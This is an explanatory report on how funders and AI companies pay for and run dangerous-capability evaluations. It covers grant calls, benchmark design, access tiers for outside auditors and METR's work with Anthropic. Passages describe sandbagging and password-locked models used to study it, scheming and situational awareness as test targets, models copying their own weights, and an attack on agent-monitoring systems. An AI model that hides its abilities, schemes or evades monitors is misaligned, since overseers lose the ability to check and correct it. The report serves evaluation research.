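A developer worried that its model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus might test the model on fixing failed laboratory experiments. If the model fails, it probably lacks knowledge that such a person would need. If it passes, it has that knowledge, but the person would still have to obtain materials, handle equipment and notice when something had gone wrong, so the result doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous.

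Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Before the exam, evaluators think there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. They expect 99% of dangerous models to pass, along with 60% of harmless ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is

0.10 × 0.99 ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.15,

or 15%, which is hardly more alarming than before. If it fails, the chance drops to about 0.3%. Now suppose the developer instead runs a trial in which untrained volunteers, with the model's help, try to grow a harmless virus in a real laboratory. Perhaps 60% of dangerous models would pass this trial and only 1% of harmless ones. A pass now raises the chance of danger to 87%, which would justify expensive safeguards. A failure lowers it only to about 4%, so the trial is worse than the exam at ruling the risk out.

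Even ruling out danger depends on how hard the testers try. If poor prompting meant that only 70% of dangerous models passed the exam, the developer would learn almost nothing from a failure, which would lower the chance of danger only from 10% to about 8%.

Open Philanthropy thought that ruling in a risk would probably require harder and more relevant tasks, adversarial testing, further tests after release and close work with subject experts, and warned that even these might not be enough. The distinction between ruling a risk in and ruling it out matters for safety frameworks because a company can reasonably dismiss a high score on a test that many harmless models would pass, as Anthropic's experts had often done.

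### Benchmarks for catastrophic risks

Open Philanthropy would pay for new benchmarks only if they were relevant to global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives. It was particularly interested in four groups of capabilities:

- **AI research and development.** An agent that could do most of the work of top AI researchers and engineers might speed up the technology faster than society could adapt.
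- **Mastery of unfamiliar, adversarial environments.** An AI system that had escaped human control would need to devise winning strategies against opponents. Open Philanthropy wanted to measure this ability across several domains, such as new games, cyber conflict and acquiring resources, without special preparation for each one.
- **Undermining human oversight.** This group included persuasion, scheming (secretly working against the people in charge) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it).
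- **Cyberoffense.** The funder wanted tests of the entire kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to doing the damage.

For cyberoffense, Open Philanthropy also wanted scores that corresponded to the abilities of specific types of attackers. It pointed applicants to the attacker categories, from amateurs to the most capable states, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on preventing the theft of AI models. A policymaker would find it much easier to understand that an agent was about as capable as a criminal gang than that it had solved 40% of a set of tasks.

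Biology is missing from the list, although the largest grant under the 2023 call went to a biology benchmark. Applicants could still propose other subjects if they described a specific way someone could cause a catastrophe and showed that the capability was necessary for it. Open Philanthropy also considered agents' skill at AI research a leading indicator of their skill at research in biology, chemistry and weapons. Agents will probably become good at AI research before other sciences because it gives quick feedback, requires little physical work and has plenty of training data, and because companies have strong reasons to automate it.

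This is plausible as an early warning but much weaker as evidence of a biological threat, because an agent could be an excellent machine learning engineer and still give poor advice on growing a virus. It also conflicts somewhat with the funder's stated preference for testing specific dangerous capabilities over general precursors.

As in 2023, the benchmarks had to test agents. High scores should require an agent to work out the necessary subtasks and complete them in the right order, all without supervision. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had generally wanted at least one task that would take a typical expert a few hours or more, but it now expected to need tasks that challenged world-class experts and took them days or more. Its example of a suitably difficult benchmark, Cybench, barely met this standard, since the fastest human team took just under 25 hours on the hardest task.

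Applicants also had to keep a representative set of tasks private and compare models' performance on the public and private sets. A model that scored 80% on the public tasks and 50% on the private ones would probably have seen some of the public answers in training, or its developer would have optimized for those tasks. Researchers had to document the model, the prompts and the scaffolding (the supporting software around the model) so that others could tell how a score was produced. Open Philanthropy preferred, but did not require, baselines from both professionals and novices, and benchmarks that worked with Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software.

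Meeting all these requirements takes a lot of expert labor. If three experts each spent three days on every task in a set of twenty, the baseline alone would take 180 days. Very difficult tasks also make it harder to see progress, because every model may score zero until one suddenly succeeds. Partial credit would help, but Open Philanthropy made it a bonus in 2025, while a continuous scale was one of its three main priorities in 2023.

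### The science of evaluation

The second area covered research on how to conduct and interpret evaluations. Open Philanthropy would consider work on any capability, provided the findings could transfer to dangerous capabilities. It described existing evaluations as more like snapshots than guides to future development.

Many of its questions concerned post-training enhancements, which are ways to improve a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), better prompts, tools and scaffolding. Evaluators did not know how much each enhancement adds, whether the gains grow with model size, or which advances should prompt them to retest an old model. Open Philanthropy cited *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, in which fine-tuning improved GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points while improvements to the agent made no statistically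 significant difference. But when METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview, changes to the scaffolding improved performance significantly. An evaluator who tests a model only once, at release, could miss such gains.

Open Philanthropy also asked whether cheap tests could predict the results of expensive ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* had found that three components could describe LLM capabilities, and that each rose by a roughly constant amount whenever computing power multiplied by a given factor. If dangerous capabilities followed the same pattern, evaluators could use a few quick, cheap tests to decide when to run a long, expensive one. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to check whether the pattern would hold for the next generation of models and to include post-training enhancements in the analysis.

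Open Philanthropy's call raised basic questions about measurement. Researchers had no agreed way to grade long tasks on a continuous scale, record how much human effort went into prompting a model, or define the minimum capability that would enable serious harm. The call also asked how anyone could be confident that a high score showed a real risk and justified taking action.

Some results could also mislead evaluators. A model may have seen the answers during training, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Researchers study sandbagging by training a model to use a skill only when the prompt contains a password, then trying to bring out the skill without the password. Because they know what the model can do, they can measure how much of its ability each method recovers. Open Philanthropy cited an experiment of this kind in which fine-tuning recovered the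 hidden skills efficiently. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because skills might be harder to recover from a model that had learned to hide them on its own.

*Evals projects I'd like to see* (2025), a personal list of projects that one of the funder's staff members published a week before the deadline, described current evaluation practice as closer to "model whispering" than to science. AI companies could get significantly better performance from their models than outside testers could, and the list included research to measure and narrow this gap, as well as bounties for beating existing scores.

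A commenter on the list worried that measuring the effects of post-training enhancements would teach people how to make models more capable, and preferred to track how much an old model improved as new techniques appeared. The staff member liked this idea too but thought that only tests of the latest models would give an upper limit on what current AI could do. The staff member also doubted that work outside the leading companies would speed up AI much, and accepted that researchers might have to keep some of the methods private. An old model would probably be enough to learn how quickly abilities grow after release, but it would not be enough to decide whether a new model is safe.

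### Access and verifiable auditing

The staff member was most enthusiastic about the third area, access for outside evaluators, which had attracted less work than benchmarks. Open Philanthropy asked which forms of access were necessary, and which merely helpful, for different kinds of evaluation.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can help to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard API | Send prompts and read the answers, as a customer does | What an ordinary user could get from the model |
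| Log probabilities | See how likely the model considered each possible next word | Whether it came close to giving a different answer |
| Helpful-only model | Test a version that does not refuse harmful requests | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Whether it has abilities that prompting does not reveal |
| Intermediate activations | Read the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the answer | Whether its internal processing fits its visible behavior |
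| Full weights | Run, change and inspect a complete copy | All of the above, with much less reliance on the developer |

Deeper access to a model makes an evaluation more convincing but creates a security problem. Someone who stole the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A company that tightens its security against skilled attackers will be reluctant to give the weights to a small nonprofit. Open Philanthropy wanted to know which barriers outside evaluators would face at such companies, and how they could evaluate models that a company uses only internally.

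Open Philanthropy also asked how much auditors need to know about a model's training to judge a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use. Its other questions were legal and institutional, including what legal protection evaluators need and who should have the right to evaluate which models.

Verifiable auditing might avoid some of these problems by letting an auditor check claims about a model without holding the model. If a company claimed that its model solves 12% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, an auditor could check this using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The company would first publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The auditor would then send the tasks, and the company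 would return the model's answers with a proof that a model matching the fingerprint had produced them. The auditor would check the proof and grade the answers. The same fingerprint could later help confirm that customers were using the model the auditor had tested.

Zero-knowledge proofs keep the weights secret, but in this version the company still sees the auditor's tasks and could train its next model on them. A secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, could protect both sides. The company would load the model, the auditor would load the test, and only the agreed results would come out, though both would have to trust the hardware maker. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a company could run its model on tasks it could not read.

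Open Philanthropy admitted that these methods would need significant breakthroughs before anyone could use them on the largest models. It asked what they would cost for models with a trillion parameters and how they could handle a model that searches the web or uses other software.

Even with better cryptography, a valid proof would show that a particular model gave particular answers, but not that the company had tried to get the best performance from it. If the company had trained the model to do badly on the test, the proof would still confirm the bad result. Auditors would therefore still need the research on sandbagging and elicitation, and probably some form of fine-tuning access. Companies can also simply trust an evaluator, as Anthropic did when it gave METR's team employee-like access in 2026.

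Open Philanthropy also offered to pay for more routine infrastructure: realistic test environments in Inspect, conversions of good existing evaluations to Inspect, and guidance on reporting test conditions and handling results that might be dangerous or classified.

### Changes from the 2023 call

The two calls had different purposes as well as different rules.

| | 2023 benchmark call | 2025 call |
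|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agents' effects on jobs, large-scale destruction and research | Capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, evaluation methods and access |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours or more for a typical expert | Days or more for world-class experts |
| Continuous scoring | One of three main priorities | A bonus |
| Private test sets | A suggestion | Part of the required scientific practice |
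| Games | A higher bar than for real-world tasks | New games among the examples of adversarial environments |
| Expected grant | $0.3–3 million | $0.2–5 million |
| Open for | About eight and a half months | About two months |

The 2025 call narrowed Open Philanthropy's scope most for ordinary professional work. Under the 2023 call, it had funded benchmarks of software engineering, office tasks and data science. In 2025, applicants with similar proposals would have needed to argue that the skill was necessary for a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy said it narrowed the subject because its existing benchmarks covered only some of the risks, and not always at a catastrophic level of difficulty. It required harder tasks because LAB-Bench was nearly saturated and OpenAI's o3 had made rapid gains on GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath.

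Other changes are less explicitly linked to the first round. Government testers had used both Cybench and LAB-Bench on unreleased models, which suggested that useful tests would find users. But Open Philanthropy cited one of the joint tests by the UK and US institutes as an example of how time and access limit outside evaluators. This experience probably contributed to the new area on access. The research on elicitation addressed the dispute the first benchmarks had left open over whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak agent.

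One commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement rejected the call's premise, dismissing companies' safety frameworks as "safety-washing" and arguing that nobody could base a decision on tests like Cybench or RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research skills. The staff member who had posted the announcement replied that AI companies were not the main audience and that voluntary frameworks should not determine how companies deploy AI in the long term. The staff member considered the two benchmarks useful though imperfect proxies that already informed safety frameworks and policy proposals. They would have to become harder and more robust, in the staff member's view, before anyone could rely on them.

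The reply concedes part of the objection, since a test that cannot show that a risk exists cannot justify a costly decision by itself. Such tests may still be useful. A low score can reassure a regulator if the testers made a serious effort, and a regulator can use a rising score to decide when to order a more expensive test.

### Grants from the call

The closing notice for the 2025 call did not list the recipients or give the total spending or the number of applications. Open Philanthropy had announced its total spending when it closed the 2023 call. Good Ventures attributes at least two grants to the 2025 call, worth $5.3 million together, but there may be other recipients.

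The larger grant gave the University of California, Berkeley $3,390,000 over three years from June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*. Dawn Song leads the project, which will test LLMs across the full kill chain, as the call had requested. The grant runs until about mid-2028, so the benchmark will have to be useful for models far more capable than those available when the project began.

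Stanford University received $1,922,145 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks*, which gives no award date. The grant funds a project by Tatsunori Hashimoto that aims to make measurements of capability less sensitive to factors such as style and scale. Style can distort a score when, for example, a grader prefers a longer or more polished answer to an equally correct short one. Under the 2023 call, Hashimoto received money to test whether agents could come up with research ideas.

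Other grants fit the call's subject but probably came from elsewhere. In February 2025, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign received $615,000 for Daniel Kang's research on zero-knowledge proofs. According to Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits*, these proofs could let a developer and an outside evaluator both verify information about a model without revealing its weights. Longterm Wiki's page of the same title attributes the money to the funder's AI governance call. A 2025 award date is not enough to identify a grant's source either, because Kang's second award for hacking benchmarks, in April 2025, came under the 2023 call.

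The OpenMined Foundation, which builds software for privacy-preserving access to data and models, received much more. Open Philanthropy supported it in April 2022 and later gave it $6,000,000 for software that lets outside researchers and auditors work with advanced AI systems while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property. Good Ventures records a further $10,943,400 over two years for using secure enclaves and PySyft, OpenMined's software for computing on data that stays with its owner, to evaluate the most advanced models. This grant is more than twice the maximum under the 2025 call, and Good Ventures mentions no call in connection with it.

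RAND, a research organization, received $10 million over three years in September 2025 for Canary, its project to develop evaluation methods, test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and share the findings with policymakers. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* describes the funding as a gift that Trevor Levin of the funder's AI governance team recommended, but doesn't link it to any call. Open Philanthropy also lists $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath and $18,548 for a dashboard of AI's biological capabilities, both far below the call's minimum.

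| Recipient | Work | Amount | Call that paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Benchmark of complete cyberattacks | $3,390,000 | 2025 evaluations call |
| Stanford University | More robust measurement of capabilities | $1,922,145 | 2025 evaluations call |
| University of Illinois | Zero-knowledge proofs for evaluations | $615,000 | AI governance call |
| OpenMined | Secure enclaves and PySyft for evaluations | $10,943,400 | None named |
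| RAND | Canary evaluation project | $10,000,000 | None named |

The last three grants total about $21.6 million, four times the amount Good Ventures attributes to the 2025 call. The Illinois and OpenMined grants both went to access, but neither of the two grants attributed to the call did. Open Philanthropy therefore seems to have funded much of its work on access outside the call, so the call's grants alone would understate its spending on the problem.

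## Anthropic's 2024 initiative to pay for outside evaluations

Anthropic announced its program on 1 July 2024, the same month Open Philanthropy closed its call for agent benchmarks. Like Open Philanthropy, Anthropic thought demand for high-quality safety evaluations was outpacing supply, but it had a more immediate use for the results because its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to test its own models against capability thresholds. It offered to fund outside work on assessments of AI Safety Levels, measures of advanced capabilities and safety, and tools for building evaluations.

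### What Anthropic asked for

The AI Safety Level assessments covered six kinds of danger. For cyberattacks, Anthropic wanted tests of whether models could find flaws, write code to exploit them and move from one compromised machine to others, nearly as well as the most sophisticated attackers. It suggested new capture-the-flag challenges, because many existing ones were too simple or had solutions online. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wanted tests of whether a model could significantly help people create such threats, or design new and more harmful ones. For autonomy, it wanted to compare models with junior, median and expert research engineers, and to test whether a model could acquire money and computing power or copy its own weights out of the company.

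Anthropic was less sure what to measure for the other three dangers. Applicants interested in national security had to work out who might misuse a model, and how, before proposing a metric. Researchers studying social manipulation first needed a theory of how a persuasive model adds to existing risks, and a way to isolate the model's contribution. Anthropic also proposed tests for misaligned models that might deceive people to get around an organization's security. Open Philanthropy had excluded alignment tests from its 2023 call for benchmark proposals.

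In the second, broader area, Anthropic wanted tens of thousands of new science questions and complete research tasks that would challenge even graduate students. Some would cover tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by working in a laboratory. If experts spent an hour on each of 20,000 questions, the work would cost £2 million to £4 million at the rates UK AISI later expected to pay for task development. Anthropic also requested capability tests in more languages, tests of the classifiers that detect harmful output, and studies of societal effects such as discrimination and over-reliance on AI.

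Anthropic meant the third area to make evaluations easier to produce. It wanted software that would let biologists build tests without coding, and large sets of answers with reliable scores for checking whether one model can grade another. It also offered to support participant networks and software for uplift trials.

Trials need thousands of participants when the expected effect is small. Suppose 5% of people can complete a difficult task unaided and 8% can with a model's help. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,050 people in each group. If the model raised the success rate to 20%, about 75 per group would be enough. A small trial can therefore miss a modest increase in danger, which could matter if many people use the model.

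### Thresholds and terms

Anthropic asked for evaluations difficult enough to measure the capabilities its policy listed for ASL-3 or ASL-4, or behavior at the level of a human expert. Much of the outside work therefore depended on definitions the company had written. An outsider might build an excellent test of AI research skill, but Anthropic had already decided what level of skill would require stricter safeguards, and its own experts would decide whether a high score showed that a model had reached that level.

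Anthropic also wanted tests where a high score would convince experts that a major incident could happen. In the terms Open Philanthropy used the following year, these tests would rule a risk in, giving fewer false alarms but missing more dangers. For a company, a false alarm means a delayed release or unnecessary safeguards, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. An outside funder might reasonably prefer a more sensitive test.

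Applicants filled in a form, and Anthropic reviewed proposals as they arrived. Selected applicants could consult its Frontier Red Team and its fine-tuning and trust and safety specialists. According to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*, they would begin with a pilot of a few weeks. Anthropic would then expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. Anthropic had hired a full-time coordinator and might invest in or acquire promising projects, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024).

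Anthropic did not state in its announcement how much it would pay, who would own a test, or whether a test's builders could publish results that reflected badly on Claude. The application page, which The Stack quoted, partly addressed ownership by stating that developers would be able to distribute or sell their work to others, including governments and other AI companies. But The Stack could not tell whether Anthropic intended to absorb successful projects and offer them to customers itself, or to support a wider group of independent companies and open projects.

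### Many questions or a few long tasks

Anthropic published ten principles for a good evaluation. The greatest contrast with Open Philanthropy's approach was over size and cost.

| | Anthropic, 2024 | Open Philanthropy, 2023 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,000 or 10,000 better than 100, other things being equal | Ten or twenty acceptable if consequential enough |
| Running the test | Efficient, automated where possible, little setup | Long and expensive runs acceptable |
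| Grading | Code, models or human trials | Human graders acceptable where automation would not work |
| Difficulty | Relevant to ASL-3 or ASL-4, or human-expert level | Hours for a typical expert in 2023, days for world-class experts in 2025 |
| Exposure to answers in training | Avoid where possible and useful | Private tasks suggested in 2023, required in 2025 |
| Human baselines | Often useful | Preferred in 2025, not required |

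A larger test gives a more precise score. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that gets half the answers right, this is roughly 22 percentage points on 20 questions, 10 points on 100, 3 points on 1,000 and 1 point on 10,000. A developer comparing successive versions of a model needs that precision because the versions may differ only slightly. Automation also lets the developer repeat the test cheaply.

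A precise evaluation can still lack construct validity. Ten thousand questions about laboratory methods could measure very precisely what a model knows about them without showing whether a novice could use its advice. Anthropic recognized this problem. It also valued high-quality, low-volume evaluations, recommended formats beyond multiple choice, and advised developers to write one to five items, run a model on them and read its responses before expanding the set. Open Philanthropy's long tasks had more realistic content but much noisier scores.

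Anthropic has since used both kinds of test. Automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up around 40% of its biological risk evaluations, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Epoch AI valued these benchmarks because they were the only tests that let outsiders easily compare results over time and between companies.

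Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic assessed whether the model could replace the highly specialized expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it could not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* pointed out how much the assessment depended on human-intensive evaluations. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for this threshold newer than an RNA design task from May 2026. Automated tests, which Anthropic preferred in 2024, therefore seem not to have been enough where the stakes were highest, although Anthropic had asked for human trials from the start.

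### Who received the money

Anthropic does not appear to have published a list of recipients. Researchers may credit the initiative in their papers, but these acknowledgments would not show which proposals Anthropic rejected, which projects it dropped after a pilot, or which tests it bought and kept private.

Without a list of grantees, outsiders cannot judge whether the initiative achieved its stated purpose of increasing the supply of good tests. They also cannot calculate how much went to AI Safety Level assessments and how much to languages, societal effects or tools. Readers of a Claude system card cannot always tell whether Anthropic paid for an outside test that appears in it. By contrast, they can use Open Philanthropy's grant records to connect a named team and sum with a benchmark such as Cybench and examine the results. The Frontier Model Forum, whose AI Safety Fund draws partly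 on Anthropic's money, also announces its grantees.

The missing information affects the company's credibility as well as the history of the program. Suppose Anthropic funded ten pilots and continued with five. It might have dropped the others because they were badly designed, or because its models had produced alarming scores that its experts considered misleading. Either reason could be legitimate, but an outsider would need to see the discarded tests to judge the decisions.

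### Should a developer pay for its own tests?

Critics raised concerns about Anthropic's self-interest as soon as it launched the initiative. SiliconANGLE warned that an AI company benefits commercially from benchmarks that show its models are better than its rivals', and that researchers might have to accept definitions of safety they disagreed with. In *Anthropic to fund the creation of more reliable AI benchmarks*, Lin also wrote that commercial interests might affect the impartiality of funded projects.

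Anthropic replied that the tests would benefit the whole field, which is a good answer to part of the criticism. If a government can buy the same test and run it on Claude, Anthropic no longer controls the conditions or how the score is reported. Rival developers can use the test too, and universities can check its questions for mistakes. Someone also has to pay for tests of the company's thresholds, and if Anthropic had not paid outsiders in 2024, it would probably have written more of them itself.

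The reply works less well for the choice of subject, because sharing a finished test does not help people who proposed a different one and received no money. The terms may also have encouraged builders to please Anthropic, since a small company hoping for a purchase has a reason to accept its largest customer's view of which scores are worrying. Anthropic has since set a stricter standard for the organizations that assess it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence to mean, among other things, that evaluators should not own equity in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they must also be economically and operationally independent of it. A test builder that relied on Anthropic's purchases might not qualify, though building a test is a more limited role than judging the company's overall safety.

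People also disagreed about whether money was the main obstacle. In an online discussion of Anthropic's policy, a defender of the company argued that no third party could yet carry out a strong audit and mentioned the company's commitment to fund new evaluators. Someone from METR replied that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity. Better tests would be of limited use if evaluators could not examine the model properly.

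### Access for outside evaluators since 2024

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes informal pre-release tests that METR ran with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The companies gave METR some non-public access and computing credits, but METR worked under confidentiality agreements and did not consider its access sufficient for a proper evaluation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote that outside evaluators still often had little time, little information and restricted access to models, which made their tests less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "appropriate" access but did not define the term.

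Anthropic began giving METR more to examine in 2025. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Testing before a model's release was still brief in September 2026, when METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. METR was not paid, which avoided the financial conflict in Anthropic's 2024 initiative, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research but did not try to verify compliance with a particular threshold.

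On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced the employee-like access that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff could share information with them much as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Infobae reports that the METR team is separate from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

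METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them if it does not reveal the withheld information. These rights followed a disagreement over control of publication. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story syndicated by NDTV, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

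Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

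In a separate assessment that began before the embedded arrangement, METR examined sensitive internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July 2026 were low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had previously made this kind of judgment with its own experts.

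Readers could not check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this limitation, arguing in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drove the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster, making the risks worse. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the public must still rely on METR's judgment and independence.

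Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to supervise it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research center that hosted some of those employees. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The later publication rights partly answer these objections, since a damaging report could embarrass Anthropic, but METR still cannot order the company to change a safeguard or delay a model.

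Anthropic can also decide which outsiders test a model. It declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report described in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). AISI had worked with the company before. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had proposed that governments require frontier developers to engage external evaluators. Such a law would make outside evaluation harder to abandon, but developers would keep much of their present discretion unless the law also determined who chose the evaluators and what they could see.

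## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

Anthropic also funded outside research jointly with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI through the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum launched in October 2023. Other contributors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Initial commitments totaled over $10 million.

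The fund helped the companies meet one of the voluntary commitments they had signed at the White House earlier in 2023, which was to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the fund would mainly support new evaluations and new techniques for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures.

A joint fund avoids one weakness of Anthropic's own initiative, since no single company picks the tests. But a test that led to strict regulation would burden all four companies, so it mattered who ran the fund.

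### From the Meridian Institute to the Forum

The Forum chose the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy that worked mostly on subjects such as climate, food and public health, to handle the fund's applications and money. Meridian was neutral in that it had no AI models to sell, but AI companies could still advise it. The launch text promised an advisory committee of independent experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies. A copy of Meridian's launch notice on Granted AI, a grants database, also mentions drawing on the technical expertise of the Forum's members.

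In its calls for proposals, the fund described itself as independent of its funders and promised that criticism of them would not disqualify an applicant. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy and could read a template of the grant agreement before applying.

Meridian then ran out of money. The Forum dates the closure announcement to June 2025, but the notice from the Meridian Institute (2025) is dated 12 May. Meridian blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding environment for American nonprofits. It planned to finish by the end of September, but *About Meridian* gives July as the closure date. Nothing suggests that the AI companies forced it out.

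In its transition notice, the AI Safety Fund presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage, along with its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. The point about the connection is reasonable, since the Forum's staff can quickly find out which tests companies need, and companies may be more willing to use the results. But a few months earlier, the fund had assured applicants that it was independent of the same developers.

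In a letter to the US AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) described itself as an "industry-supported non-profit." By late 2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The Forum now funds tests of biological danger and, according to its *AI-Bio Workstream*, also works on common approaches to the thresholds at which a model's biological capabilities become a concern.

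The change removed a layer of protection against the companies' influence, but there is no public sign that the Forum has rejected a project for criticizing a member. Outsiders would have trouble spotting such a case because they can see only the winning proposals. They also cannot tell who chose the second round of grantees. Applications closed in January 2025, when Meridian still ran the fund, and the Forum announced the winners in December. It called the review process rigorous but did not identify the reviewers.

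The Forum also controls the remaining money. It plans to spend it on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security, and it will presumably decide which bottlenecks are urgent.

### Invited researchers and deployed models

In the first round, which began in April 2024, Meridian awarded grants by invitation for new methods of evaluating frontier models, including benchmarks and red-teaming. Inviting researchers is faster than running an open competition, but it favors those the organizers already know.

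The fund planned to name its first grant recipients in July 2024 but did so in November, in an update on its website. The Forum's later announcement, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum*, refers readers to that update for the first cohort. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, a June 2025 post on its biology grants, describes two projects that were almost certainly in that cohort, because both finished in early 2025, before the second round paid out any grants. SecureBio built a virology test, and Nemesys Insights built a benchmark on bacterial threats.

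In April 2024 the Frontier Model Forum also announced that the fund would support research only on deployed versions of general-purpose models. It did not explain why. The rule had practical advantages, because researchers can study a released model through the ordinary API without negotiating access or signing a confidentiality agreement, and others can repeat the work.

Under the deployed-models rule, a grantee could discover a dangerous capability only after customers had the model. Deployed models also come with safeguards, so a low score might mean that the model refused to help rather than lacked the skill. Open Philanthropy had tried to distinguish refusal from lack of skill in its 2023 call, and the rule makes that harder.

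The fund loosened the rule for biology in its next calls. Its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity covered frontier models, their applications and related tools, such as AI programs for biological design, and did not limit projects to deployed versions. Its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity still required a focus on frontier models "and their deployed versions." Both calls linked to the Forum's definition of a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model keeps this status until a better one has been widely deployed for a year, so researchers did not have to study the latest model.

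### The open calls and the eleven grants

The biosecurity and cybersecurity calls opened on 18 November 2024, with proposals due on 20 January 2025. The fund planned to support eight to ten projects across the two subjects, with $350,000 to $600,000 each for up to a year. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents opened on 16 December, with a limit of $500,000 per project and a deadline of 31 January. These grants were smaller and shorter than Open Philanthropy's.

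For biosecurity, the fund requested benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies on whether LLMs could help people misuse biology or avoid oversight. It also requested safeguards, including methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model and for making openly released models harder to tamper with.

The cybersecurity call covered tests of whether models could find new software flaws and automate complex attacks. Its unusually specific instructions for uplift studies required researchers to recruit a representative group of people and compare AI assistance with other help, such as internet access, ordinary software tools or expert coaching. This is much more informative than comparing it with no help, because real attackers already have search engines and tools. The fund also wanted psychologists to help test whether models could deceive people, and researchers to develop ways of forecasting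 AI's effects on cyberattacks.

The agent call focused less on measuring capabilities and requested ways to verify an agent's identity, detect tampering and notice unexpected behavior, as well as tests of watermarks and other labels for AI-generated media.

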